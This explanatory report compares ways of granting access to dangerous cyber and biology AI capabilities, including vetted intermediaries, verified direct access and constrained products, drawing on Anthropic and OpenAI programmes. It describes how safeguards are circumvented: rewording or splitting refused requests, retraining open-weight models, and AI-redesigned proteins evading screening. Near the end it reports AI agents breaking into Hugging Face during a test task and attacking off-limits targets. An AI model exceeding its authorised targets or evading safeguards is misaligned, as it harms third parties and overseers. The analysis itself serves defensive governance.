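# Routing dangerous AI capabilities through vetted specialist intermediaries

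## What it means to route an AI capability through an intermediary

Companies that build artificial intelligence models mostly sell direct access to them. A customer types a request (a prompt) and reads the answer. For a few abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or designing pathogens, direct access is risky because the seller cannot easily tell who is asking or why. One alternative is to route requests through a specialist intermediary, a small vetted unit that operates a restricted model on behalf of others and is accountable for its use. The requester, the person or organisation that wants a result, describes the problem and gets back a finished piece of work. Police forces use forensic laboratories in much the same way. A detective sends in a stained shirt and receives a report without running the DNA test herself.

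The design has two main alternatives. Under verified direct access, the developer checks users' identity and purpose, and lets them operate the model themselves with fewer requests blocked. Under general release, any customer can use the model, and safeguards block dangerous requests.

### Why the same ability protects and harms

A capability is dual-use when people can use it both to protect and to harm, often through the same request. The clearest examples are in software security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working means of using it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run many firewalls. Anyone able to connect to an OpenBSD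 machine could have crashed it remotely. The maintainers needed the same information to fix the flaw that an attacker would have needed to exploit it.

Exploits are even harder to sort into good and bad. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI and cyber defence, gives the example of a proof-of-concept exploit, a small demonstration that a flaw is real. Defenders with a long list of suspected flaws use such demonstrations to decide what to fix first, but criminals can build them into malware.

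Biology and drug research have the same problem. Chemists want a drug-discovery model to recognise toxicity so that they can avoid toxic compounds, but someone else can use the same model to find them. Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* mentions researchers who used such a model to find more than 40,000 potential toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

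Most biology is far less dangerous than this. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological requests a model should refuse, recommends refusing one class of content to almost everyone, opening a second class to verified scientists under institutional oversight, and leaving the rest open to everyone. Most arguments about access concern the second class. A model that refuses too much there blocks legitimate requests by mistake (false positives), which hinders working scientists.

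### From handing over software to lending it

Developers who worried about misuse used to ask which parts of an AI system to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that this question has no good answer for dual-use technology, because no level of practical knowledge enables only the beneficial uses. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that tended to produce offensive text. The researchers left out the last piece of code the model needed to generate text, so it was unusable as released. Users who found a substitute for that code online had all of the model's capabilities.

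Shevlane observed that a developer can keep a model's file on its own servers and still let other people use the model in limited ways. He called this structured access, and it needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. His main early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved customers used over the internet.

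Two of his other examples come closer to an intermediary. Some laboratories print DNA to order, so the customer receives DNA without touching the machine, and the laboratory must screen each order for danger. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the AI company DeepMind gave biologists the protein structures that its AlphaFold 2 model had predicted for the virus, without building an interface to the model.

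Shevlane expected critics to object that this concentrates power in developers' hands. He replied that open release lets people use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, and that a real public say would require governments or independent bodies to set the terms of access. His point about what "democratising" AI means is fair, but it depends on institutions he could only describe in outline.

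The question became pressing on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general sale and, under the name Project Glasswing, gave it to a group of large technology firms and some 40 other organisations that look after critical software. Those organisations operate the model themselves, so Project Glasswing was verified direct access on a small scale. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out in *Beyond Glasswing* that they had described something similar a year earlier, in the report that became *Asymmetry by Design*. For more dangerous models, that report proposed that the owner admit very few users and run simulated attacks as a service for everybody else.

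### Six arrangements, from open to closed

It helps to ask the same three questions of every arrangement. An operator here is a person who can prompt the restricted model and see its raw output, meaning its answers before anyone has reviewed or trimmed them.

| Arrangement | Who types the prompt | Who sees the raw output | Who answers for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | The same person | The user, if anyone can identify them |
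| General release with safeguards | Any customer | The customer, unless a safeguard blocks it | The customer under the terms of use; the developer for the safeguards |
| Verified direct access | Approved users | The same users | The approved organisation; the developer for approving it |
| Constrained product | The product's builder, in advance | Nobody on the customer's side | The builder and the developer |
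| Managed service | The intermediary's staff | The intermediary's staff | The intermediary; the developer for approving it |
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | The developer's staff | The developer |

Suppose a regional hospital wants to know whether an intruder could break into its patient-record system. It bought the system from a supplier, and a couple of its staff handle security among other duties.

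**Open weights.** An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The hospital's staff install it on their own machine and tell it to attack a test copy of the system. This keeps patient data in the building, but nobody checks that the staff own the system they are attacking, and a criminal can download the same file. Built-in refusals offer limited protection. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites work in which further training removed the safeguards from open-weight models and recovered hazardous information about pandemic agents. The review also describes a way of locking a model's weights that makes such retraining less effective. Anderljung and Hazell stress that the developer cannot recall the model if its safeguards fail.

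In a **general release with safeguards**, the developer keeps the model on its servers and adds safeguard classifiers, separate programs that screen requests or answers and block those flagged as dangerous. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, works this way. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, it shares an underlying model with the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but prompts on biology, chemistry or cyber security can trigger a classifier that passes the conversation to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happens in under five per cent of sessions.

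This would partly meet the hospital's need. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for the company's vetting scheme, says any user can do threat modelling, sort security alerts and find vulnerabilities in their own source code. But it also says the classifiers may interrupt users who are checking whether a suspected way in really works (exploit validation), which is what the hospital wanted to find out.

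Under **verified direct access**, the hospital proves who it is, describes its security work and gets the model with fewer blocks. Its own staff type the prompts and see all of the output, including working exploits. By default, Anthropic limits approved organisations to work on their own code, products and infrastructure, which would suit the hospital. It can also narrow or withdraw access. Biology has had the same arrangement. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists approved biology researchers among the first users of Mythos 5.

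Permission to use the model does not give a hospital the skilled staff needed to run it. Ee and Kraprayoon observe that hospitals need people who can supervise a new tool and integrate it without disrupting operations, but that they compete for security specialists with richer employers such as banks.

A **constrained product** is software that runs the restricted model in the background for one fixed task, so users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives the example of a repair tool that returns suggested patches and offers no way to ask for an exploit. The hospital's staff would press a button and read a list of weaknesses, with severity ratings and proposed fixes.

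However, the hospital can only make requests that the builder anticipated. For example, Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, reads source code that the customer owns. A hospital that bought its record system probably doesn't have the source code, though the supplier does.

**Managed service.** The hospital hires an approved security firm. The firm's staff agree the limits of the job, run the model against a test copy of the record system, discard false findings and write a report explaining how an intruder could get from the appointments page to the records and how to close that route. The hospital never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic defines the arrangement the same way in its current rules. The drawback is that outsiders now have a way into a sensitive system. *Asymmetry by Design* lists the resulting risks to privacy, intellectual property and security, and adds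 that the fee may be too high for the organisations that need such testing most.

Under **internal use only**, the developer keeps the model to itself, so the hospital has no intermediary to ask for a test. The hospital may still benefit without knowing it if the developer finds a flaw in the record software and tells the supplier, who sends out a patch. But the hospital will not learn whether its own installation has a weak password or a forgotten server. If the developer agrees to test the hospital, the developer becomes an intermediary itself.

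The ranking is only approximate in the middle. Customers of a constrained product can't use the model freely, but thousands of them might be able to trigger it. A managed service gives far fewer people access to the model, but each of them can ask it anything the developer's blocks allow.

### Vetting the user and moving the work

Verified direct access and a managed service both begin with background checks, but they differ in who runs the capability afterward. Verified direct access lets each approved user run it, so the capability is still in many hands, even if they are better hands. In a managed service, the intermediary runs it for them.

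In a hypothetical group of 200 hospitals, if each gave three approved people direct access to the model, 600 people could prompt it and copy its output. If ten security firms with fifteen operators each served those hospitals instead, only 150 people could. Each additional hospital would add three people under direct access but none under the managed service, as long as the firms' existing operators had time to serve it.

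Using an intermediary matters because vetting can't rule out later misuse. A developer can confirm that an applicant works for a hospital, but not what she will do with the model next spring or whether someone will steal her password. Anthropic made a similar argument in August 2026. It wrote that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can try to steer the model, and that the risk is much lower when users receive only specific outputs such as a patch or an alert. Anthropic gave no figures, so this is a judgement rather than a finding, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes.

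Routing a capability through an intermediary doesn't remove all the risk. A requester can lie about owning the system it wants tested, and the intermediary has to catch the lie. The finished report can also be dangerous, since attackers could steal a list of unrepaired security holes in a hospital's records system. So an intermediary has to control what it releases as well as who uses the AI.

One of those controls can be used without the other. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends trusted research environments for hazardous biological data, where approved scientists bring their code to a secured store, run it there, and take away only results that have passed a risk check. The scientists still run the analyses themselves, but they can't remove the raw data.

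### The forensic-laboratory pattern

Forensic science has written rules for this kind of service. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025) is the statutory code for England and Wales, and its current version has been in force since 2 October 2025. The code requires every laboratory with two or more practitioners to appoint a senior manager who is accountable for its compliance and risks, and to run background checks on its staff. Parliament approved these rules to keep bad evidence out of court, not to keep forensic techniques from criminals, so an AI intermediary would need the same steps for a partly different purpose.

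1. **Request.** The police say what they want to know. Before starting, the laboratory must check that it can lawfully do the work, that it has enough competent people, and that the proposed tests would answer the question. The security firm would do the same with the hospital, and would put the limits of the test in writing.

2. **Intake check.** The laboratory compares each exhibit with its paperwork and looks for damage or tampering. If it rejects the submission, it must record the reasons and tell the sender. For the AI service, the counterpart is proof that the hospital runs the system and has authorised the test. A stranger posing as the hospital should get no further than this.

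3. **Examination.** Practitioners agree a strategy in advance and work from it. They should also avoid information that has no bearing on the task, such as a suspect's previous convictions, because it could colour their judgement. In the AI service this is the only stage at which anyone prompts the model, and the operators would keep to the agreed systems.

4. **Second review.** A competent colleague checks the findings on which the conclusion depends. Where a finding rests on a practitioner's experience more than on objective data, the checker must work blind, without seeing the first answer. Applied to the hospital, a second specialist would try to reproduce the break-in independently. That catches a model's false alarms, and it also puts a second pair of eyes on what the first operator has been doing.

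5. **Report.** The laboratory explains which information supports its conclusion and declares whether it complied with the code. Results that it sends out early must carry a warning that they are provisional. The hospital's report would describe the weakness and the repair, and the reviewer would remove any working exploit that the hospital does not need.

6. **Audit.** The laboratory must audit its case files, its information security and its methods, each method at least once every four years. If an audit suggests that it may have reported misleading results, it must treat them as failed work, and it must tell the regulator about failures that could affect an investigation or a trial. An AI intermediary could log every prompt and every answer, which gives its auditors a fuller record than most laboratory notebooks. They would have to compare that record with the list of accepted requests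 as well, to see whether any operator had used the model for a job that nobody had commissioned.

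## The case for letting only specialist units operate the model

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting security firms run restricted models for clients who would not have access to the models themselves. The argument for this arrangement starts with the lack of adequate safeguards for wider access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* states that making a model like Claude Mythos Preview widely available would require highly robust safeguards against cyber misuse, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. Those safeguards must also be precise, because defenders and attackers often send the same request.

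Anthropic has since built safeguards that are strong but not precise. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the models it sells to everyone carry conservative safeguards that block most cyber work. These stop criminals, but they also block much of what a hospital's security officer would want to do.

People who favour intermediaries reply that the security officer needs her own system repaired, not the ability to break into systems. A patch applies to one program, whereas someone who can get a model to write exploits can target any program. This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's August 2026 judgement that specific outputs are much less risky than direct access. Someone with direct access can keep rewording a refused request or splitting a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces, which someone who only receives a patch can't do.

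Anthropic also claimed that the fastest way to reach defenders is to build the model into the security products and services that hospitals and utilities already pay for. Speed matters to Anthropic because it expects attackers to get similar models before long.

OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) also argues that acting on a model's findings takes skill. A list of flaws protects nobody until someone has worked out which ones an attacker could use, which systems contain them, and how to deploy a fix. Security firms already know their customers' systems and do this work for a living. If that is right, many requesters would get more from a good service than from the model itself, and would lose little under the restriction.

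Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets only specialists operate its security models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces that use its models directly, and Anthropic approves direct users too. Ee and Kraprayoon's proposal for more dangerous models is closer to a specialists-only rule. Still, the two companies' programmes show how routing access through specialists works in practice.

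### Anthropic's rules for serving clients

A security firm needs two approvals before it can use Anthropic's restricted models for a client. It first joins the Cyber Verification Program, which lets it use the models on its own systems. It then applies for what Anthropic calls external use, and must apply again for each additional service or product. Anthropic treats serving customers without this second approval as a breach of its terms and grounds for removal from the programme.

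The rules recognise three kinds of offering, one of which is a managed service. A firm that wants to run a managed service must explain how it works, who operates the model and what customers receive. The firm may give customers only finished work that its staff have reviewed.

A constrained product must serve defensive security work. The applicant explains what the product does, who uses it and how, and supplies a link to it. Anthropic insists on retaining data from these products and accepts them only at Defense Access, the lowest of its three access tiers.

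An unconstrained product is any other product for customers, such as one that lets them prompt the model. Anthropic does not yet take applications for unconstrained products, so an approved firm can't resell its access through a chat window.

Exploit development and authorised break-ins belong to the higher tiers, so the limit on constrained products means that no firm may sell a hospital a program that runs a full simulated attack with Anthropic's models. A hospital that wants such a test has to hire people. The rules thus keep a human specialist in charge of the work that most resembles a real attack. They also steer organisations slightly towards intermediaries, because Anthropic tells those that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply.

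Every application lists a security contact and the name and job title of the company officer who signs it off. The forensic code similarly requires an accountable senior manager. But a statutory regulator enforces the forensic code, whereas Anthropic is enforcing a contract, and the penalty under its rules is to narrow or withdraw the firm's access.

Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. It has already checked the firm's identity and credentials at the first stage, so it uses this time to examine the service. The evidence at this point is mostly the applicant's own account of how the service will work. The list of what to prepare does not include a trial run or an inspection, so a firm that described careful review but did little of it could probably get through.

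### How Claude Security returns findings without exposing the model

Anthropic runs its own constrained product, the source-code scanner Claude Security, and moved the scans to Mythos 5 in August 2026. The product is in beta testing with Enterprise plan customers.

An administrator switches on Claude Security and connects up to eight code repositories. Claude reads the code and writes a threat model, which describes who might attack the software and how. A Mythos model then scans for flaws. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* describes several stages of verification, in which Claude critically reviews its own findings before the customer sees them. The customer gets a list of findings, each with a severity rating, a file and line number, supporting evidence and advice on a fix. The first scan takes minutes to hours, and later scans follow changes in the code.

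Mythos, the restricted model, only reads the code and lists the flaws it finds. When a programmer clicks to fix a flaw, the job passes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on whatever models the customer's organisation already has. A person must approve each patch. Customers can also discuss their findings in a chat, which runs on a model they could use anyway.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, customers don't need approval from the Cyber Verification Program to scan their code. Mythos scans run only in Anthropic's web application, and the version that programmers can install in Claude Code uses the models in their accounts. This is probably the best example in favor of intermediaries, because a company that Anthropic has never vetted for security work can have its code examined by a model it isn't allowed to prompt.

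The separation isn't complete. Customers can edit the threat model and add documents about their systems, and Claude uses both when deciding what to report. This information is useful because source code alone doesn't show how a hospital has set up its servers, but it also lets customers influence the scan's results.

Customers may scan only their own code, so they cannot scan open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and reuse) unless those projects are part of their codebase. For important open-source projects, Anthropic operates the model itself. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in this work the company's models found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities over six months, of which its staff could check only about 6,000.

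In response, Anthropic started a faster service, *OSS Scanner*, in October 2026. It offers maintainers of established, security-critical projects free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. Maintainers who enrol receive the reports as soon as each scan finishes, with no human review.

Anthropic therefore skips in its own service the review that it requires from firms running a managed service. It can reasonably argue that the recipients maintain the code, chose the faster option, and can judge a report about their own project better than most reviewers. But Anthropic also planned at first to have its deliverables reviewed, and it made review optional once the findings far outnumbered the reviewers. A security firm with a long queue of clients would feel the same pressure to relax its review.

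### OpenAI's partners at the keyboard

OpenAI launched its partner programme in June 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reported that participating firms could use GPT-5.5 in the security products and services they sell, while direct access to the model stayed with the firms. The partners range from specialist testers such as NCC Group and SpecterOps to large consultancies such as Accenture and PwC. By September the programme had become the Daybreak Defense Network, which OpenAI said included more than 35 products and partner-operated services.

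OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two ways to take part, which match the two kinds of offering Anthropic accepts. In a product integration, the partner builds approved capabilities into a tool customers already use, with bounded tasks and selected outputs. In a managed service, trained partner staff remain "hands-on-keyboard" and the customer receives the outcome.

SentinelOne, a security company, uses the models in its Wayfinder service to help its experts analyse risky code, malware and signs of a break-in. Sophos uses them to check whether an attacker could really follow a suspected route into a customer's systems, which is nearly what the hospital wanted to know about its patient records. The models cite the evidence behind each verdict, and Sophos's analysts review the proposed remedy. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, combines signals from that traffic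 with the models' analysis to decide which flaws need attention first and to propose patches.

Darktrace, whose software monitors networks for unusual behaviour, has been more specific about what customers can't do. Digital IT News' *Darktrace Joins OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program* reports that its integration will limit both inputs and outputs, and that customers won't be able to use OpenAI's capabilities as a general-purpose cyber assistant.

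Judging by Anthropic's application form, OpenAI is more involved than Anthropic in building these services. A firm registers its interest with OpenAI, which gets in touch if the work looks suitable. OpenAI's engineers then help the firm build and test the service, including its controls, before launch.

OpenAI's published commitments are looser, though. It wrote that the safeguards "can include" identity checks, defined limits on testing, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work. It is firm on the central point that only the approved partner, not the customer, has access to the model. It also says partners agree the boundaries of each job with the customer and review the findings before anyone acts on them. But a hospital would have to ask the firm whether a particular service logs its prompts.

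### Gatekeepers in biology

In biology, the nearest counterparts control access to data and software. The Paraphrase study, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA manufacturers' screening systems missed them. Publishing every detail would have shown people how to evade screening, but other scientists needed some of the details to check the work. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise, in which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, manages access to the sensitive material.

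The data and code are sorted into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. A scientist who wants the material tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she intends to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves, the scientist signs an agreement suited to her case, with a non-disclosure clause, and receives the data. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The arrangement also allows for declassifying material once the risk has passed, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

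IBBIS decides which scientists can have the files, but it doesn't do their work for them. Once a scientist has the files, IBBIS relies on her to keep the agreement. For this argument, the scheme is a well-run form of verified direct access in which an independent committee does the verifying.

Trusted research environments give tighter control, because the data stays in a secure store and only checked results leave. Health researchers already work this way with OpenSAFELY in England, the SAIL Databank's secure platform in the UK and a national collection of Covid-19 records in the United States. Some of these environments publish a log of every job run on real data.

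*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes extending the method to biological data that could teach an AI model to design dangerous viruses. The checkers would then look for hazardous genetic sequences and usable laboratory protocols as well as privacy breaches. They would also stop researchers from removing the parameters of any model trained on the most hazardous data, since the model could pose much of the same danger as the data.

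The proposal sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls at each step. It would apply only to newly created data.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Access control | Main technical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | None, or optional monitoring | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Audit logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, limits on download rates |
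| 2 | How viruses with animal-pandemic potential spread between species or escape detection | Accredited identity | Hardware keys and hidden marks that help to trace leaks |
| 3 | What makes human viruses transmissible, severe or resistant to immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use | Trusted research environment |
| 4 | How variants of likely pandemic viruses become worse than the natural strains | Advance screening | Trusted research environment with further identity checks and records of where data came from |

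The case for controlling data rests on early experiments. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect complex organisms out of its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. When other researchers trained it further on human-infecting viruses, it got better at predicting their sequences and which variants of the Covid-19 virus escape immunity. The data evidently matters, and anyone who has it can undo a developer's decision to leave it out. The proposal describes its levels as hypotheses that would need revision if models learn enough from plain sequences.

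They would put an independent Pathogen Data Board in charge of the rules, with guaranteed deadlines for decisions and an appeals process. They would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. A secure environment with enough computing power to train AI is expensive, so they want the US Congress to pay for a shared one. The health examples show that researchers can do useful analysis without removing data from a secure environment, but none of those examples involved large-scale AI training.

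SentinelOne's experts do the analysis for a client, but neither IBBIS nor a trusted research environment does this for a biologist. Anthropic's rules don't make such a service possible either, because the Cyber Verification Program relaxes only cyber safeguards, and those on research biology stay in force at every tier. It is unclear whether any laboratory runs a restricted biology model for outside scientists.

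Such a service may be harder to design than one for computer security, where the operator can often hand over a repair and withhold the exploit. A vaccine team, for example, might want to know which mutations would help a virus escape immunity. The list that answers their question is also the kind of information that the proposal would place at level 4. An operator could instead return something based on the list, such as a vaccine design that allows for those mutations. But the team would then have to trust the design without seeing the evidence for it, which few scientists would accept.

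### What the position has to prove

The case for specialists-only access depends on four claims: fewer people operate the model, experts judge the requests, auditors have one place to look, and sharing the model's outputs is safer than sharing access to it. Evidence from existing programmes supports some of these claims better than others.

Routing work through a firm reduces the number of operators only if the firm limits how many of its staff use the model. Anthropic caps approved users at 75 per organisation in its middle tier and 25 in its highest. Defense Access has no cap by default, so a large firm running a managed service at that level could give the model to as many staff as it liked. A consultancy the size of Accenture or PwC could have more operators than many hospitals combined. Knowing that there are 35 services is therefore little help in estimating how many people can use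 the model.

Expert judgement is easier to defend, at least for managed services. A safeguard classifier processes only text, whereas a security firm can phone the hospital, read the contract and refuse a job that looks suspicious, and the IBBIS committee can ask whether a proposed experiment makes sense. Constrained products lose this advantage because nobody considers each request as it arrives. Claude Security's customers promise to scan only code they have the right to scan. Connecting a private repository requires credentials that can read it, but a thief might have those too.

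Specialist firms are easier to audit if they all use the model through its developer. Anthropic requires participants in its programme to let it retain data so that it can watch for misuse. Some customers are exempt, but only for work on their own systems, so Anthropic should have a record of the prompts each firm writes on behalf of clients. An auditor could then compare firms in a way that would be impossible if each kept its own logs. These records can show that an operator attacked a particular server, but the auditor would have to check the firm's own files to see whether the client owned it. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would make a single audit across firms harder to run.

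The claim that outputs are safer than access needs the most qualification. Each finding from Claude Security explains how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw, and may include a diagram of the route. Anthropic has good reason to include this, because programmers need to understand a flaw to fix it properly, but it reveals much more than a patch would. Even a patch reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new. TrendAI, an OpenAI partner, uses OpenAI's models to study patches this way so that it can protect customers sooner, and attackers can make the same comparison.

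The claim holds in a narrower form. A thief who steals the hospital's findings learns how to attack the hospital, but gains no ability to find flaws elsewhere. If only the hospital uses the flawed program, the harm stays there. But Claude Security also reports flaws in open-source components that customers have built into their software, and thousands of other organisations may be running the same component.

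## The case for giving verified users direct access

Supporters of verified direct access argue that the people who look after a system are best placed to examine it. A hospital's engineer knows that the radiology scanners run an operating system nobody can upgrade, and that a contractor set up the appointments page in a hurry. A security firm has to discover these things itself or hear about them from the hospital, which may not think to mention them.

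Security research is also hard to put into a request. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes researchers who form a theory about a flaw, test it, trace how several components interact and try to reproduce odd behaviour, all before they know whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Each answer changes the next question, so a researcher who had to send every question to an outside firm would lose time at each step, and the firm's staff would have to guess what she was looking for.

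Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He added that fewer unnecessary refusals help researchers keep their momentum. OpenAI published this as a customer's endorsement, so it is weak evidence. SpecterOps is also one of the firms that OpenAI lets serve clients. Atkinson's experience suggests that a skilled person should operate the model, but that person could work for an intermediary as easily as for a client such as a hospital.

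Some work also comes up too often to send to an intermediary. According to Anthropic, many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. A large software company changes its code many times a day and can hardly commission a report on each change. But a constrained product could do the routine checks, so the case for direct access is strongest for work that is both frequent and unpredictable.

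Another argument for direct access is the number of people who need help. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities and tools. A few dozen firms could not run the model by hand for all of them, which is a good reason not to rely on managed services alone. It is a weaker reason for direct access, because a product like Claude Security can supply some of those capabilities without letting customers prompt the model.

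### Matching the capability to the defender

Ee and Kraprayoon make a more general argument in their 2025 proposal for "differential access." They want developers to give defenders an advantage by deciding which groups get which capabilities. They point out that withholding a capability from everyone doesn't keep it from attackers for long. Attackers can use open-weight models that are slightly behind the best ones, steal a model, or, if they work for a capable intelligence service, build their own. Defenders who had waited for access would then face attackers with better tools than theirs.

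Under the proposal, a developer first judges how dangerous a capability is, then rates possible users on their maturity (their ability to use the tool securely) and their criticality (how much other people depend on them). The developer should widely promote the use of low-risk capabilities, even with financial incentives. For riskier ones, it should check identities, monitor use and favour defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers. For the most dangerous, it should refuse access by default and admit only a select few users.

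A hospital with few security specialists is critical but not mature. It might therefore get early help with a modest tool but, for the strongest one, only simulated attacks run by the model's owner. Ee and Kraprayoon thus support both direct access and intermediaries, and a developer has to decide how dangerous a model must be before only specialists operate it.

### From 50 organisations to three tiers

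Project Glasswing started in April 2026 with roughly 50 organisations. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more, based in over 15 countries. The new group added more companies from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many of them maintain code that other organisations rely on. Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on them could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A regional hospital would not meet that standard, although the supplier of its record system might.

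During those months Anthropic ran its older Cyber Verification Program alongside Glasswing. It had a single level of access and relaxed the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models, which anyone can buy. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with one programme of three tiers, all of which include its restricted Mythos models. Anthropic said Glasswing members would move to the highest tier. An independent researcher with a paid subscription can now apply to use a Mythos model, whereas in April only organisations Anthropic had picked could use one.

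The tiers differ mainly in how much attacking they allow. Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into a system, and a red team is a group that plays the attacker in such tests. An API key is a password that lets a program use the model.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | The same kinds of testing on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and research into the most severe techniques |
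| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the security work | Proof of experience in offensive testing | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced every seven days | Adds phishing-resistant login, background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic | Adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |

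For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks an established testing firm for one credential that it can check independently. The credential can be an accreditation from an industry body such as CREST, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A smaller firm can instead show a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a document from a recent job. An in-house red team must name its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The US government takes part in reviews for Specialized Access.

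Anthropic relies on organisations to attest to most of the security controls, but it can enforce the seat limits itself. Every administrator counts as a user, and if an organisation goes over its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone. From 15 December 2026 Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access and stop accepting long-lived API keys.

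The regional hospital would probably qualify for Defense Access, which would let its staff check a suspected way into the record system. But it has no red team to name on the Red Team Access form, so it would have to hire a testing firm for a full simulated break-in. Direct access and a managed service would each cover part of the hospital's security testing.

### Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and GPT-6 Cyber

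OpenAI offers two levels of direct access. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating incidents, and individuals can apply for it. Daybreak Red is for more advanced work, including vulnerability research and simulated attacks. Only organisations can apply for Red, though a few individuals have access as exceptions. Both levels are for internal security work, and firms that want to serve customers must go through the partner programme.

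OpenAI's models refuse requests in two ways. Separate safeguards screen requests, and the model itself is trained to refuse some. When OpenAI introduced the two levels in August 2026, Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the separate safeguards. Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

OpenAI measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. Sol responded to 1.5 per cent of them with its usual safeguards and 2 per cent under Daybreak Blue, so Blue users were hardly better off than the public for this kind of work. GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95 per cent. The test did not measure the quality of the responses. In another OpenAI test, on finding and reporting vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, which OpenAI thinks is because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports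 were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

OpenAI has since restricted Blue users more tightly on its newer models. Blue users of GPT-6.2 Astra get the standard safeguards, which OpenAI relaxes only under Red. With the earlier GPT-6 Astra, Blue users see fewer refusals if their organisation also has Red approval. However, OpenAI is extending early tests of Astra for defensive work to more Blue organisations and to individual researchers.

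The strictest terms apply to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November 2026. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's framework for judging dangerous capabilities. GPT-5.6-Cyber was rated High, one level lower. Only a select group of Daybreak Red customers got the model at first, and OpenAI planned to give the rest of that tier access over the following weeks. OpenAI must also approve each Red organisation for this specific model and verify its security setup. By default, programs can reach the model only from approved networks.

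OpenAI's own research helps explain the caution. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that OpenAI researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. The vulnerabilities included 588 that were previously unknown. The exploits could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine complete control of it.

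A model can also cause harm when its user is honest. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only authorised targets, and tested it by giving it a hard task surrounded by easy, off-limits targets. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber attacked an off-limits target in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and in no runs once OpenAI added its safety instructions. Keeping the model to authorised targets matters more for direct access than for managed services, because a hospital's part-time security staff are less likely than professional testers to notice when it strays.

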